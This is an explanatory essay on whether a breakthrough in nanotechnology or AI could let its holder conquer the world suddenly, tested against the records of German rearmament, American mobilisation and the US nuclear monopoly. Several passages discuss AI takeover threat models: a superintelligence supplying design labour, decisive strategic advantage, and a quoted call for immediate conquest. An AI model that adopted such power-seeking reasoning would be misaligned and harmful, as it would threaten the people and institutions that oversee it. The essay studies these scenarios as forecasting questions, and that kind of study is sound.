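# Historical precedent and the prediction of sudden world conquest through a technological breakthrough

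## The claim, the counterclaim and the terms they use

Some writers on technology predict that whoever first makes a powerful enough technical advance could conquer the world within days or months. Others reply that every past bid for conquest took years of visible preparation, and that forecasters should therefore give such predictions less weight. A well-known early version of the prediction appears in *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced general readers to molecular manufacturing. Drexler wrote that a state with the assembler breakthrough could create a decisive military force, "if not literally overnight, then at least with unprecedented speed". An assembler is a hypothetical machine, far too small to see, that would bond atoms and molecules together one after another according to a plan. It could build a vast range of structures, including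 more assemblers, so a handful might grow into an industry without anyone having to build factories first.

Nobody has built such a machine. When the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked into Drexler's concept, its staff described their understanding of it as "highly limited". Damien Sullivan (1997), a contributor to the Extropians email list for futurists, saw no reason to assume that anyone could develop the technology. Both sides of the dispute over conquest mostly assume that the machine works and ask what its first owner could do with it.

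Writers have imagined very different owners for the breakthrough. In a passage that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, the science writer Ed Regis imagined the first nation with nanotechnology building weapons against which no other country had a defence, and thought clever people with a lot of luck might get there in a garage. Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter from a later popular book on nanotechnology, describes a scenario in which Japan leads, Europe follows, the United States catches up late, and smaller programmes cannot keep pace. The economist Robin Hanson found the small-laboratory version hard to take seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who expected much faster change than Hanson did, partly agreed. Yudkowsky (1999) put the minimum for a sudden takeover at a small country or a very large corporate laboratory, and thought a large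 country more likely. The owner matters because a small group can hide more easily but has far less to fight with.

### The argument from precedent

In August 1997, members of the Extropians mailing list discussed the question in a thread called "Goo prophylaxis", after "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume everything around them. Nick Bostrom, then a graduate student in philosophy, had called it "very dubious" to assume that the first nanotechnology power would not obtain world dominion. Mark Grant (1997) replied by rewriting Bostrom's sentence as if posted in 1937, with "nuclear" in place of nanotechnology, and again as if posted in 1337, with "gunpowder". Grant wrote that people had feared this many times and it had not happened, because a balance of power soon forms wherever several groups can develop the same technology.

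The joke shows that the fear has been wrong before, and Carl Feynman (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, offered a reason why it would be wrong again. He doubted that engineers would go straight from the soft machinery of living cells to machines made of diamond-like material. A machine made of soft material places atoms imprecisely, so each generation can build only a somewhat stiffer successor. Feynman listed four such steps between protein and diamond, each taking "thousands of genius-years", or thousands of years of work by good scientists and engineers. He argued that nobody would complete them all alone and in secret, and that the world would have spent years fighting with cruder weapons by the time anyone had the final ones.

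Join Feynman's mechanism to Grant's history and the result is an argument with three premises:

1. Past bids for conquest followed years of preparation.
2. A future breakthrough would need similar preparation before its holder could win a war with it.
3. Preparation on that scale is visible, and it gives rivals time to respond.

Sudden conquest therefore deserves a low probability.

In this argument, *preparation* means everything between having a new ability and being able to win with it: design, production, training, organisation, supply and political consent. The *bottleneck* is the step that determines how long preparation takes.

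*Breakthrough* is a more contested word. Anders Sandberg, another contributor to the list, asked in 1999 what "the breakthrough" of computers or of modern medicine had been, and concluded that technology advances on "a broad front, not a race for a single breakthrough". den Otter (1999), writing under that pseudonym, replied by focusing on the product rather than the science. Many people may know the outlines of a technology while only a handful have the first working weapon or the first greatly enhanced mind. The useful sense of the word for a forecast about war is a technical advance, reached over a short period, that gives its first holder an ability rivals lack. Such an advance can happen even in a field where the underlying knowledge has spread widely.

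The argument depends more on the premise about visibility than it first seems to, because slow preparation alone does not protect rivals. The *lead* is the time between the first actor's breakthrough and the nearest rival's equivalent. If the lead is one year and each side needs five years of preparation, the first actor is ready in year five and the rival in year six, so the first actor faces an unprepared enemy for a year. If each side needs only a week, the gap is still one year. Bostrom made much the same point in a reply to Feynman (1997), arguing that if all the powers work equally hard, the one that starts ahead should get there first.

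Slow progress gives the rivals time to do something other than follow at the same pace. They can copy the design, steal it, outspend the leader or form an alliance. They can also start a *preventive war*, one that a state begins now because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. They can do these things only if they notice the leader's project. Feynman (1997) thought they were bound to notice, since a project of that size has to raise its resources by selling products or by extortion, and both are "highly visible activities". He added that companies other than Ford make cars and countries other than Britain use railways. Bostrom was less sure, because a firm can sell a product without revealing how it makes it, and an army could run its secret projects on better computers without telling anyone where the computers came from. He also suspected that even slow progress would include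 one small step that brought a huge military advantage, in which case a rival a single generation behind would be about as badly placed as one a century behind.

Having time to respond also does not guarantee a calm response. In a 1997 paper archived by the Foresight Institute, the physicist Mark Gubrud warned that abrupt shifts in real and perceived power would probably bring large-scale rearmament and war well before the technology levelled off. If he is right, the outcome could be a catastrophe even if the premise about visibility holds and sudden conquest fails.

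### Two rival approaches

One group of critics disputes the premise that a future breakthrough would need similar preparation. They argue that preparation was slow in the past for reasons that a breakthrough might remove, so the precedents are misleading. Self-replicating machinery might remove the wait for factories, and what Drexler called design-ahead, designing things before the tools to build them exist, might remove the wait for blueprints. On this view, a technology should be judged by studying the technology itself. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Professional intuitions*, told Hanson that anyone who wanted to know what nanotechnology could do should ask Drexler or go to work for a company in the field, "not extrapolate from the rise of agriculture".

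In the 1997 thread, Bostrom (1997) asked Feynman to suppose that a superintelligence able to do a thousand genius-years of work in a short time arrived before nanotechnology or early in its development. Bostrom argued that the bottleneck would then be the molecular tools, and that the technology would mature almost instantaneously. Feynman entirely agreed. The leading sceptic in the exchange therefore accepted that preparation could become very short if something supplied the design labour, and the remaining question was whether anything would. Artificial intelligence entered the debate as a replacement for the engineers.

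Removing one bottleneck may only expose another. Mark Grant (1999), who said he worked for a chip designer, objected that applications were only just starting to use features his employer's chips had offered for years. He expected the software to be "a long time coming" however powerful the hardware became. People wrote practically all software by hand at the time, and his objection depends on programmers' labour staying scarce.

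The other approach considers what a rational holder of the technology would gain and lose by acting, rather than how quickly it could prepare. In September 1997 Bostrom, in *Goo prophylaxis*, proposed as a point of near consensus that, ethical motives aside, "the benefits would outweigh the costs" for a nanotechnology power that chose to eliminate its competitors, provided it was able to. Within two days, Peter McCluskey (1997) objected that the calculation assumes an attacker who can predict the result, when a partly successful first strike would leave a powerful enemy with a new motive for revenge. Feynman had already argued that nanotechnology would lower both the cost and the profit of conquest, since a power that can make almost anything cheaply has little to take from its neighbours. Both sides therefore used cost-benefit reasoning, Bostrom to predict conquest and Feynman to predict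 restraint.

Some people also doubted that holders would make this calculation at all. The programmer Hal Finney (1997) thought Bostrom had a point about the gains, because the usual case for trading with people instead of enslaving them fails if the conqueror can absorb their resources and run them perfectly. But a day earlier Finney had written that the game-theory argument would not persuade most people, because they would not destroy innocent lives to remove a possible future competitor. Sullivan likewise saw no guarantee that the first nanotechnology power would follow the theory, even if the theory were sound.

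### Could, how soon and would

These exchanges conflate whether the holder could conquer, how soon it could do so, and whether it would choose to. Yudkowsky (1997), answering Grant's joke about 1337 and 1937, touched on all three in a few lines. He held that nanotechnology could subdue an enemy "within days", that gunpowder could not, and that nuclear weapons "could have done that, but we didn't". On his reading, gunpowder is a precedent about ability and the bomb is a precedent about choice, so only the bomb leaves open what a bolder owner might have done. Historians can dispute his reading of the American nuclear monopoly, but the distinction between ability and choice would still hold.

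Written as a probability, the forecast is a product:

P(sudden conquest) = P(could) × P(soon, if it could) × P(would, if it could and soon)

The absence of sudden world conquest from the historical record is evidence that the product of ability, speed and willingness is small, but it does not show which factor makes it small. To use invented numbers, one forecaster might assign 0.05 to ability, 0.5 to speed and 1 to willingness, while another assigns 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Both get 0.025. If a new technology then clearly gives its owner the ability, each forecaster raises the first number to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The forecast that relied on inability rises to 0.5, while the one that relied on restraint rises only to 0.05, so two forecasts that were equal now differ by a factor of ten.

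The factors also affect one another. A holder that expects to lose its lead within months has a reason to act that a holder with a secure lead lacks, so the answer to "how soon" affects the answer to "would". Finney (1997) observed that one power must often have held an overwhelming but temporary military advantage over another, and must often have been tempted to strike. Every such case in which the stronger side held back is much better evidence about its willingness to strike than about its ability to do so.

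### What counts as conquest

*World conquest* means gaining and keeping control over all rival powers. Part of the disagreement arises because some people have a lesser result in mind. In 1999 Yudkowsky traced his differences with Hanson to how each of them pictured the technology. He argued that even crude nanotechnology would be "enough to conquer most countries" once it could slip past security and set off small explosions at precisely chosen points. Such an attack could kill a country's leaders or wreck its command posts, but the attacker would still have to replace the government, collect taxes and stop any successor from fighting on. A 1999 reply in the thread *Principle of Nonsuppression* called setting up a stable empire "a rather different ballgame" from destroying the world, which it described as relatively easy.

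Winning a battle falls even further short of conquest, because it defeats one force in one place and the loser may have others. Disarming a rival comes closer. Bostrom (1997) wanted the dominant coalition to dissolve the military machines of states that refused to cooperate and make sure those states never acquired dangerous nanotechnology, but not to exterminate their populations. A single strike that destroyed a rival's weapons would not achieve this, because the rival could rebuild. The coalition would have to watch and coerce every holdout indefinitely, and a power that can do that already has most of the control that conquest would give it.

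Deterrence requires much less of a state. The state only has to be able to make an attacker lose more than it could gain, even if it has no prospect of winning the war. Bostrom conceded to Feynman that nuclear weapons would seem to keep some deterrent force against the early stages of nanotechnology. So the holder of a breakthrough could be safe from every rival and still be unable to conquer those that still had nuclear missiles.

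In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the ability to conquer the world a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a technological or other advantage large enough to permit complete world domination. A state could have such an advantage and never use it, so showing that it has one does not show that it would conquer the world. Being able to conquer most countries is not enough, since one rival with a working deterrent is enough to deny a state this advantage.

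### The main positions

Drexler's 1986 claim was about what a leading state could do and how fast. Yudkowsky went further and argued for conquest. In a message that Grant quoted in 1999, Yudkowsky said he was "fully in favor" of Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company, "immediately conquering the world" as soon as it had the technology, to stop anyone else from getting it. He later moved the argument from nanotechnology to AI that improves itself, and debated it at length with Hanson in 2008.

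Hanson (1999) objected on economic grounds. *Dreams of Autarky* grouped self-sufficient "genie" nanotechnology with space colonies and a local AI takeoff as dreams of a future in which some part of the economy hardly depends on the rest. Hanson argued that the worldwide division of labour made people rich and that they are unlikely to give it up for a long time. If so, whoever makes a breakthrough will still need suppliers and customers, which will make it hard to take the world by surprise.

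Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related case for AI in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds a system with an overwhelming effect, others will have built slightly worse systems that already have large effects, so the world will have changed visibly by the time the strongest one arrives. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, accepted that progress would be gradual but denied that this rules out a decisive strategic advantage. In *Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to Decisive Strategic Advantage* (2019), he reasoned that when everything moves faster, a lead of a few months can matter as much as a lead of decades did in the past. A year later he cited the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque as precedents for small forces quickly taking over large regions. Mike Treder had already used Pizarro in *Nano-Guns, Nano-Germs, and Nano-Steel*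 (2006) to argue that a sole nanotechnology power could win quickly.

Governments' advisers now ask similar questions about AI. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security leaders to examine how AI affects deterrence and the projection of force. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) collects papers on competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to build AI with abilities as general as a person's. Its contributors consider whether such a system would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive power to more actors.

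## What took the time in past preparations for war

The argument from precedent starts from the claim that past bids for conquest followed years of preparation. Economic historians have counted the money, steel and machines that went into German rearmament from 1933 to 1939 and American mobilisation from 1940 to 1944, so these two cases allow a fairly close check. The United States was not bidding for conquest, but it had to build, from a very weak start, forces that could cross two oceans and defeat other great powers. A conqueror would have to do at least as much.

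### Germany, 1933 to 1939

Hitler's government inherited very little military strength in 1933. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade conscription, so the country had few trained reservists young enough to fight. The last governments before 1933 spent practically nothing on their forces, according to the online archive German History in Documents and Images. But the army had worked secretly with Soviet Russia since 1921 on training and on banned weapons, and from 1926 it planned with the civilian government for 21 divisions by 1938, according to the encyclopedia article *German rearmament*. Counting Germany's preparations from 1933 therefore leaves out some years of design and training.

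The German government raised military spending quickly once it wanted to. An article in *Populo* (Spring 2019) gives spending of 1.9 billion Reichsmarks in 1933, 10.8 billion in 1936 and 30 billion in 1939, a rise from 3 to 23 per cent of national output. The historian Roger Moorhouse, in *How was Germany able to afford the astronomical cost of rearmament*, puts the share at 1 per cent in 1933 and 20 per cent in 1938. The figures depend on what each writer counts, but the rise is similar in both.

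In an interview with Laurence Rees, Adam Tooze, an economic historian of Nazi Germany, said that Germany originally planned to rearm in stages. The army would spend about four years building a defensive force and then add the means to attack, which by 1934 meant armoured divisions. In the summer of 1936 the army forced through a much larger and faster programme that Tooze called "essentially unsustainable". Germany could not afford to maintain so large a force, so by 1939 it would have to slow down, stop or go to war. In the autumn of 1938 the regime added a plan for an air force of 20,000 aircraft, which Tooze estimated would have taken about a third of the country's output in peacetime.

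A lack of factories was not the main thing delaying Germany's preparations for war. In *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) compared German and American metalworking, the group of industries that makes most weapons. They put German metalworking output at 103 in 1936 and 160 in 1939, with 1929 output as 100. Investment in munitions plants kept growing from 1937 to 1939, even though purchases of finished arms stagnated. By the end of the war, American investigators estimated that Germany had more machine tools (powered machines for cutting and shaping metal) per worker than the United States.

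Good designs and efficient production methods took longer to develop than factories took to build. According to an account of the early German air force on the website Weapons and Warfare, the industrial base came together surprisingly fast, but the bombers planned for 1934 and 1935 fell short of what the air planners had asked for. *Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II*, by Budraß, Scherner and Streb, uses the annual audits of seven aircraft firms to trace the boom in output after 1941 to fixed-price contracts introduced in 1937 and a 1938 order to concentrate on a few types of aircraft. The full benefit of these prewar decisions came years later, and most accounts credit the boom to the armaments minister Albert Speer. Tooze notes in *The Wages of Destruction* that even with the design settled and the factory running, the simplest fighter took six months to go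 from raw material to finished machine.

The factories' worst shortage was of metal. Williamson Murray points out in *Strategy for Defeat* that coal was the only raw material Germany had in abundance. According to the *Populo* article, the country still imported about a third of the raw materials it needed in 1939, including 45 per cent of its iron ore and 99 per cent of its aluminium. Germany bought foreign ore with foreign currency, which it earned by exporting manufactured goods. Making those goods used steel and factory time that could have gone into guns, so each acceleration of rearmament cut into the exports that paid for it.

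The regime's Four Year Plan of 1936 was an attempt to replace imported oil, rubber, steel and rare metals with synthetic products and low-grade domestic ores, according to *Flucht nach vorn*, a paper on the Nazi economy. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) calls these measures "far from fully effective". With foreign currency almost gone, the government shifted steel towards exports and cut the armed forces' allocation for 1939 from 530,000 tons to 300,000. As a result, according to the *Populo* article, production of infantry rifles and mortar shells stopped, the army's order for 61,000 new machine guns fell to 13,000, and 300 infantry battalions were still living in tents at the end of the year.

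German rearmament was thus limited by the supply of imported raw materials, and ultimately by the foreign exchange to buy them. Historians came to this view fairly late. Davie (2021), in *Why did German air power decline in effectiveness*, recounts that in the 1980s Murray, Horst Boog and Richard Overy stressed the limited capacity and efficiency of the aircraft industry, and that Tooze later moved the emphasis to the balance of payments. Tooze argues that the shortage also forced Germany to arm the army first and the air force afterwards. The older explanation may still be right for aircraft, but it does not explain why a government intent on war stopped making rifles.

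Germany had about four years to train soldiers, since conscription returned in 1935. As a dictatorship, it needed hardly any time to secure political consent, though politics did rule out the slower programme that would have kept exports and armaments in balance. The regime had not solved the problem of supplying a long war. Harrison and Voth describe how it planned to seize food from conquered land in the east because it could not make Germany self-sufficient.

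### The United States, 1940 to 1944

When France fell in June 1940, the US Army Air Corps had about a tenth as many aircraft as Germany, and the army had no heavy tanks, according to Todd Harrison (2026) in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*. *Restoring the Primacy of Army Mobilization Planning* (Devine, 2025) describes the two decades of planning before then, from a 1920 law that ordered the government to plan for industrial mobilisation to an Army Industrial College that taught officers the subject. But the planners lacked public support for fighting overseas. Congress cut the army's authorised strength to 137,000, and isolationist opinion was so strong that the army based its mobilisation plans on defending the western hemisphere.

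In the United States, political consent to prepare for the Second World War came in stages. After war broke out in Europe in September 1939, President Roosevelt allowed Britain and France to buy American arms for cash. A year later Congress passed the country's first peacetime draft, with short terms of service. Lend-Lease, which sent arms to allies without immediate payment, followed in early 1941. The War Department did not ask what it would take to defeat the Axis powers until April 1941. By the eve of American entry into the war, it had a plan for more than 8 million soldiers, 90,000 tanks and 42 billion rounds of ammunition.

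The factories were waiting for the army to decide what sort of war it would fight. Until it did, it could not specify which products it needed or how many, and manufacturers could not order tools without knowing both. William Knudsen, whom Roosevelt had put in charge of production, kept receiving vague requirements from the services and complained that he wanted to know "how many pieces of each kind".

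Once the orders came, tooling took longer than expected. Hacker (2025), in *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet*, reports that planners between the wars had allowed 18 months for mobilisation, but that many items needed two to three years to reach full production, even with competitive bidding abandoned and regulations waived. Planning did help where it had involved manufacturers directly. More than 90 per cent of wartime ordnance contracts went to companies that the army had surveyed in peacetime, and the Winchester company judged that this peacetime contact with the army had saved a year in expanding production of the M1 rifle.

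American metalworking output grew for about four years before levelling off after 1943. According to Ristuccia and Tooze's figures, with 1929 as 100, it stood at 83 in 1939, 115 in 1940, 183 in 1941, 264 in 1942, 374 in 1943 and 382 in 1944. The United States had conditions that few countries can expect: factories idle since the Depression, supply chains mostly safe from attack, and enough wealth to put 43 per cent of its output into the war at the peak.

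Soldiers were easier to find than rifles, and some recruits trained with sticks because there weren't enough guns. Todd Harrison concludes from the history of American wars that drafting people is much faster than equipping them. The United States had got around this problem in the First World War by relying on its allies. It made only 10 per cent of the artillery and tanks and 20 per cent of the aircraft that its forces used, and its allies supplied much of the rest. Even so, American troops did not enter major combat in large numbers until the summer of 1918, more than a year after Congress declared war.

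The services already had weapons such as the M1 rifle and the B-17 bomber, so design accounted for little of the wartime delay. Supply accounted for a good deal, because everything had to cross an ocean. Enemy action sank 21.5 million tons of Allied and neutral shipping during the war, according to Harrison and Voth, and American shipyards did not build ships faster than they were lost until 1943.

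Lack of political consent held back American preparations for war until 1940 or 1941. After that, the bottleneck was converting and tooling factories. An earlier vote in Congress would have produced the finished army as much as two years sooner, but the tooling would still have taken two to three years.

### Owning a weapon and knowing how to use it

Output figures don't include the time an army spends working out how to use a new weapon. In *Cavalry to Computer*, the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich (1994) counted as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, changes that multiplied the fighting power of armed forces, often by ten or more. He argued that each required new technology, working systems built from it, new ways of operating and new organisations, and that none of these was sufficient alone.

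Siege artillery is his most striking example of delay. Roger Bacon's recipe for gunpowder dates from 1267, and cannon appeared on European battlefields in significant numbers about sixty years later. Almost another century passed before they changed war. Until the 1420s, besieged towns surrendered mainly because they ran out of supplies. Then many more began to surrender because gunfire had wrecked their walls.

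A large part of that century's delay came from the time it took to improve the gun, so slow-witted generals were not the only cause. Krepinevich also lists the changes gunmakers made. They lengthened the barrels, which made the shot faster and more accurate. Cheaper iron cut the cost of a cannon by about a third, and preparing powder in grains made it stronger. By the 1420s the gun was a much better weapon than it had been in the 1320s. Organisation took time too, because armies needed siege trains to move the guns and a treasury able to pay for them. By 1442 the French crown was spending more than twice as much on artillery as on older kinds of equipment.

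The two causes are easier to tell apart in the history of tanks. At Cambrai in November 1917, nearly five hundred British tanks broke the German line along twelve kilometres within hours, but the British had made no plans to exploit a breakthrough that fast. In 1940, by Krepinevich's account, the British and French armoured forces roughly matched the German ones in size and quality, and both sides had modern aircraft and radios. But the Germans had spent the years between the wars working out how to use tanks, aircraft and radios together, and France fell in six weeks.

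Brett Steele's *Military Reengineering Between the World Wars* (2005), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares how armed forces adopted the internal combustion engine. The Italian, British and American armies bought tanks and trucks but largely kept their old ways of fighting. The French army and the US Army Air Corps changed their methods, but on assumptions that turned out to be wrong. France had the best tanks in western Europe but used them under a slow, tightly controlled doctrine designed to spare its conscripts. The Air Corps relied on daylight bombing without fighter escort, which proved unworkable. Steele credits the Soviet army, the US Marine Corps and, for short campaigns only, the German army with getting the new methods broadly right.

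Steele found that large changes usually came after years of small experiments. People needed time to understand the problem even when the machines were available, and organisations resisted change until it was obviously necessary or a new generation of leaders took over. Steele classified the armies already knowing how the war ended, which makes the successful ones look more far-sighted than they may have been. Doctrine also doesn't fully explain the outcomes in his cases. The American army failed to adapt in peacetime but still won, through adaptable troops and enormous production.

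In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz turned such observations into a general theory, which he calls *adoption capacity*. To adopt a military innovation, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. Horowitz predicts how fast an innovation will spread, and who will gain from it, based on how much money and organisational capacity it requires.

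Aircraft carriers require a lot of both. In a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz writes that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918. As the world's best operator of battleships, it at first thought of the carrier's aircraft as spotters for battleship guns. The Japanese and American navies worked out how to use the ship as a mobile airfield. Steele dates general acceptance of the carrier task force to after Pearl Harbor in December 1941, 23 years after the carrier was invented.

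The theory allows for some weapons that do not need decades of learning. Albert Chavez, who reviewed the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, writes that Horowitz sees nuclear weapons as very expensive but organisationally undemanding, since even a rudimentary one gives its owner enormous power. A similar breakthrough could avoid much of the delay that held back cannon and carriers. Krepinevich also describes shorter transitions. He gives roughly half a century for the change from wooden sailing warships to the dreadnought, the first battleship armed only with big guns, and about fifteen years for nuclear weapons together with their missiles and doctrine.

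### Whether rivals noticed

Germany hid its rearmament at first, partly by keeping the cost off the government's books. In March 1935 it announced that it had an air force and brought back conscription, both in open breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Anyone could now see what was happening, and nobody stopped it. The History Learning Site (2012) sets German and British military spending side by side, as shares of GDP:

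| Year | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 8% | 2% |
| 1936 | 13% | 5% |
| 1937 | 13% | 7% |
| 1938 | 17% | 8% |
| 1939 | 23% | 22% |
| 1940 | 38% | 53% |

Tooze observes in *How do we avoid the pitfalls of appeasement?* that before 1914 the great powers had rarely spent more than 3 to 5 per cent of GDP on their armed forces, even while building fleets of battleships. Germany was far above that by 1936, a signal that was hard to miss. Britain responded, and by 1940 it was putting a larger share of its economy into the war than Germany was. The response came soon enough to keep Britain fighting but too late to prevent the war or save France.

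Winston Churchill later argued that other countries could have prevented German rearmament without losing a single life, and that "It was not time that was lacking". According to the history page that quotes him, the chance had gone once Hitler became chancellor. In either case, Germany's rivals had years of warning, as the premise about visibility predicts, but the warning did not lead to the outcome that the argument from precedent requires. The rivals also had to be willing to act, and being able to see a country's factories does not make its rivals willing.

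Britain's response shortened the time to war, an effect missing from the argument. Tooze told Rees that the Germans saw British rearmament begin in earnest in early 1939, just as shortages forced them to scale back their own. They expected the balance to be worse for them between 1940 and 1942, and Hitler chose to fight before that happened.

Navies kept a closer watch on one another. France began building the first seagoing ironclad fleet in the late 1850s, and Britain matched and then overtook it. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had partly caught up by 1910. Krepinevich found that no single power held a prolonged monopoly in any military revolution of the past two centuries. He then asked whether catching up "fairly quickly" is quick enough, since the admiral in charge of the German programme was alarmed throughout those four years.

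Rivals were much better at counting equipment than at understanding how the other side meant to use it. In 1940, Britain and France could compare tank numbers and find them about equal. The campaign in Poland had shown the German method eight months earlier, but the French army still did not adapt. Rivals can see steel, conscripts and building sites, but they may get no warning of a new idea about how to fight. A breakthrough prepared mostly through ideas would therefore be harder to see coming than German rearmament was.

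### How the choice of cases affects the estimate

A future aggressor might need less time to prepare than Germany and the United States did. Both were industrial states arming against peers, so they needed huge quantities of weapons, and the time it takes to build 90,000 tanks is a poor guide to the time needed to beat a weak opponent. They also mostly used the same kinds of weapon as their enemies, so any advantage had to come from numbers or skill, which are slow to acquire. A force with a weapon its enemy cannot counter may need far fewer of them, as some swift conquests suggest. The American timetable also includes two years when the country was at peace and reluctant to go to war.

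The German case is also biased in the opposite direction, because Germany attacked before it was ready. The six years from 1933 to 1939 therefore understate how long full preparation would have taken. The navy went to war with 56 operational submarines, barely more than a third of its 1918 strength. Tooze writes in *Chartbook Newsletter 25* that Germany's likely inferiority at sea and in the air was evident by the late 1930s, and that the regime had not devised a Blitzkrieg strategy to make up for it. The attack on France in 1940 was a gamble, and its planners knew it could lose the war. Its success can easily make Germany's preparations look more complete than they were.

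Estimates of the necessary preparation based on when wars began will therefore count some states as ready when they were gambling. They will also leave out most states that started to arm and then gave up or were deterred by stronger rivals. The record supports the first premise for wars between great powers with familiar weapons, where preparation took years even under favourable conditions, but it does not establish a minimum for every kind of war.

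The cause of each delay matters more for a forecast than the total delay. Physical limits, such as Germany's shortage of ore and the width of the Atlantic, accounted for surprisingly little of the time. Most of the years were spent on building industry, on people learning, and on governments deciding what to do. A new technology might shorten some of these delays and leave others unchanged.

| Component | What took the time in these cases | Where the duration came from |
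|---|---|---|
| Design | Gunmakers needed about a century to make cannon that could reliably break walls; German bombers of the mid-1930s fell short of requirements | Human learning, helped along by better industry |
| Factories and tooling | Many American items took two to three years to reach full production; a simple German fighter took six months to make | Industry |
| Raw materials | Germany lacked ore and the currency to buy it, and cut its own arms orders in 1939 | Physics for the location of the ore; industry and politics for the length of the shortage |
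| Training | Germany had about four years of conscription before the war; American recruits waited for weapons to train with | Human learning, slowed by industry |
| Doctrine and organisation | Navies took 23 years to agree on how to use aircraft carriers; most armies misjudged the tank | Human learning, and politics inside the armed forces |
| Supply | American shipyards more than covered Allied shipping losses only from 1943; Germany never secured its food | Industry, with distance as a physical limit |
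| Political consent | The United States took until 1941 to plan for an offensive war; the German dictatorship needed almost no time | Politics |

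## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. For just over four years, the United States had a weapon that no rival could yet build. This is the closest case in modern history to the breakthrough that Drexler and Yudkowsky described.

Yudkowsky claimed that the United States could have used nuclear weapons to subdue an enemy within days. The evidence for checking this includes the number of bombs, the aircraft that could carry them, and what American officers expected the bombs to achieve. Some Americans, including the mathematician John von Neumann, urged a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, but the government refused.

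### A jump in energy, but not in cost

An atomic bomb splits the nuclei of atoms, which releases vastly more energy for the same weight than a chemical explosive gets from rearranging the bonds between atoms. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 12,500 tons of TNT, as much as 3,000 B-29 bombers could carry in ordinary bombs. Explosives had improved slowly for centuries before that. In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2025), AI Impacts, a group that studies past technologies for clues about AI, estimated that the gain in explosive power per kilogram equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

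The first atomic bomb could not have been a weak one. Each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that can split others, but in a small lump of uranium or plutonium too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. A bomb therefore needs a minimum amount of material, called the critical mass, and a bomb with that much is already enormously powerful. AI Impacts argued in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that people could have known about nuclear reactions for hundreds of years, and worked on them a little every year, without ever making a bomb only slightly better than TNT.

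Paul Christiano expects slightly worse versions of a powerful AI system to arrive before the powerful one. The atomic bomb fits this pattern poorly, and in 2018 he treated it as an exception with a known cause. He wrote that physics offers only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge gap between chemical and nuclear energy. He concluded that a general expectation of gradual progress doesn't justify a strong prediction about explosives.

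Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, found that nuclear weapons did not immediately make explosive power much cheaper. She put the cost of producing one more early 200-kiloton weapon at about $25 million, or $125 for each ton of TNT it replaced. Nuclear weapons did save aircraft, crews and time, because one bomber could now do to a city what had previously taken hundreds. But the United States already had hundreds of bombers and had used them to burn most of Japan's large cities, so its gain was smaller than the energy figures suggest.

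### From two bombs to a usable force

The US government kept the size of its stockpile secret for decades. It eventually released an official count, with the following totals for the end of 1945 and the middle of each later year.

| Year | Bombs in stock | Means of using them |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 46 B-29s modified to carry atomic bombs at the end of the war |
| 1946 | 9 | 23 of the modified B-29s still operational at the end of the year |
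| 1947 | 13 | 22 modified B-29s; a decision in the last weeks of the year to build a strong atomic force |
| 1948 | 50 | About 30 modified B-29s; first delivery of the longer-range B-36 |
| 1949 | 170 | A war plan that called for 133 bombs; first Soviet test in August |
| 1950 | 299 | War in Korea from June, which set off a large expansion |

Even these figures overstate the strength of the early force, because nobody kept the bombs ready to drop. In April 1947 the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. The official count is a little higher, perhaps because it includes cores that lacked other components. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), President Truman learned the true state of the stockpile that year, and someone in the room remembered that he "looked grim and gray".

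The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it took 39 men more than two days to assemble an atomic bomb, and the armed forces had too few teams trained to do it. Jacob Battle writes that in 1947 Strategic Air Command, the air force's long-range bomber force, was at half strength and had no access to atomic bombs or their assembly. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission guarded both.

In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, defence officials asked Truman to transfer the bombs from the Atomic Energy Commission to the military. Truman told them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" and kept it in civilian hands, according to a diary entry by the Commission's chairman reproduced in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020). Any nuclear attack in those years would have had to begin with the Commission handing over bomb parts to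 the military.

The early bombs weighed about 10,000 pounds each, and only a specially modified B-29 could carry one. The aircraft had a range of a little over 4,000 miles, too short for a round trip from the United States to most Soviet cities. Three air force generals studied the problem in the autumn of 1945 and concluded that the United States would need bases overseas. The war plans of 1948 put them in Britain, in Egypt near the Suez Canal, and on the Japanese island of Okinawa. Even with a nuclear monopoly, the United States depended on British consent, and on British troops to defend the airfields in Egypt. The B-36 could reach the Soviet Union from American soil, but Strategic Air Command did not have its full force of them until 1951.

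Some of the delay had physical causes. In 1946 technical problems threatened to close part of the plant at Hanford, Washington, that made the plutonium for the bomb cores and the polonium that helped start the chain reaction. Meanwhile, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, was struggling to keep the essential parts of his organisation together as the country demobilised.

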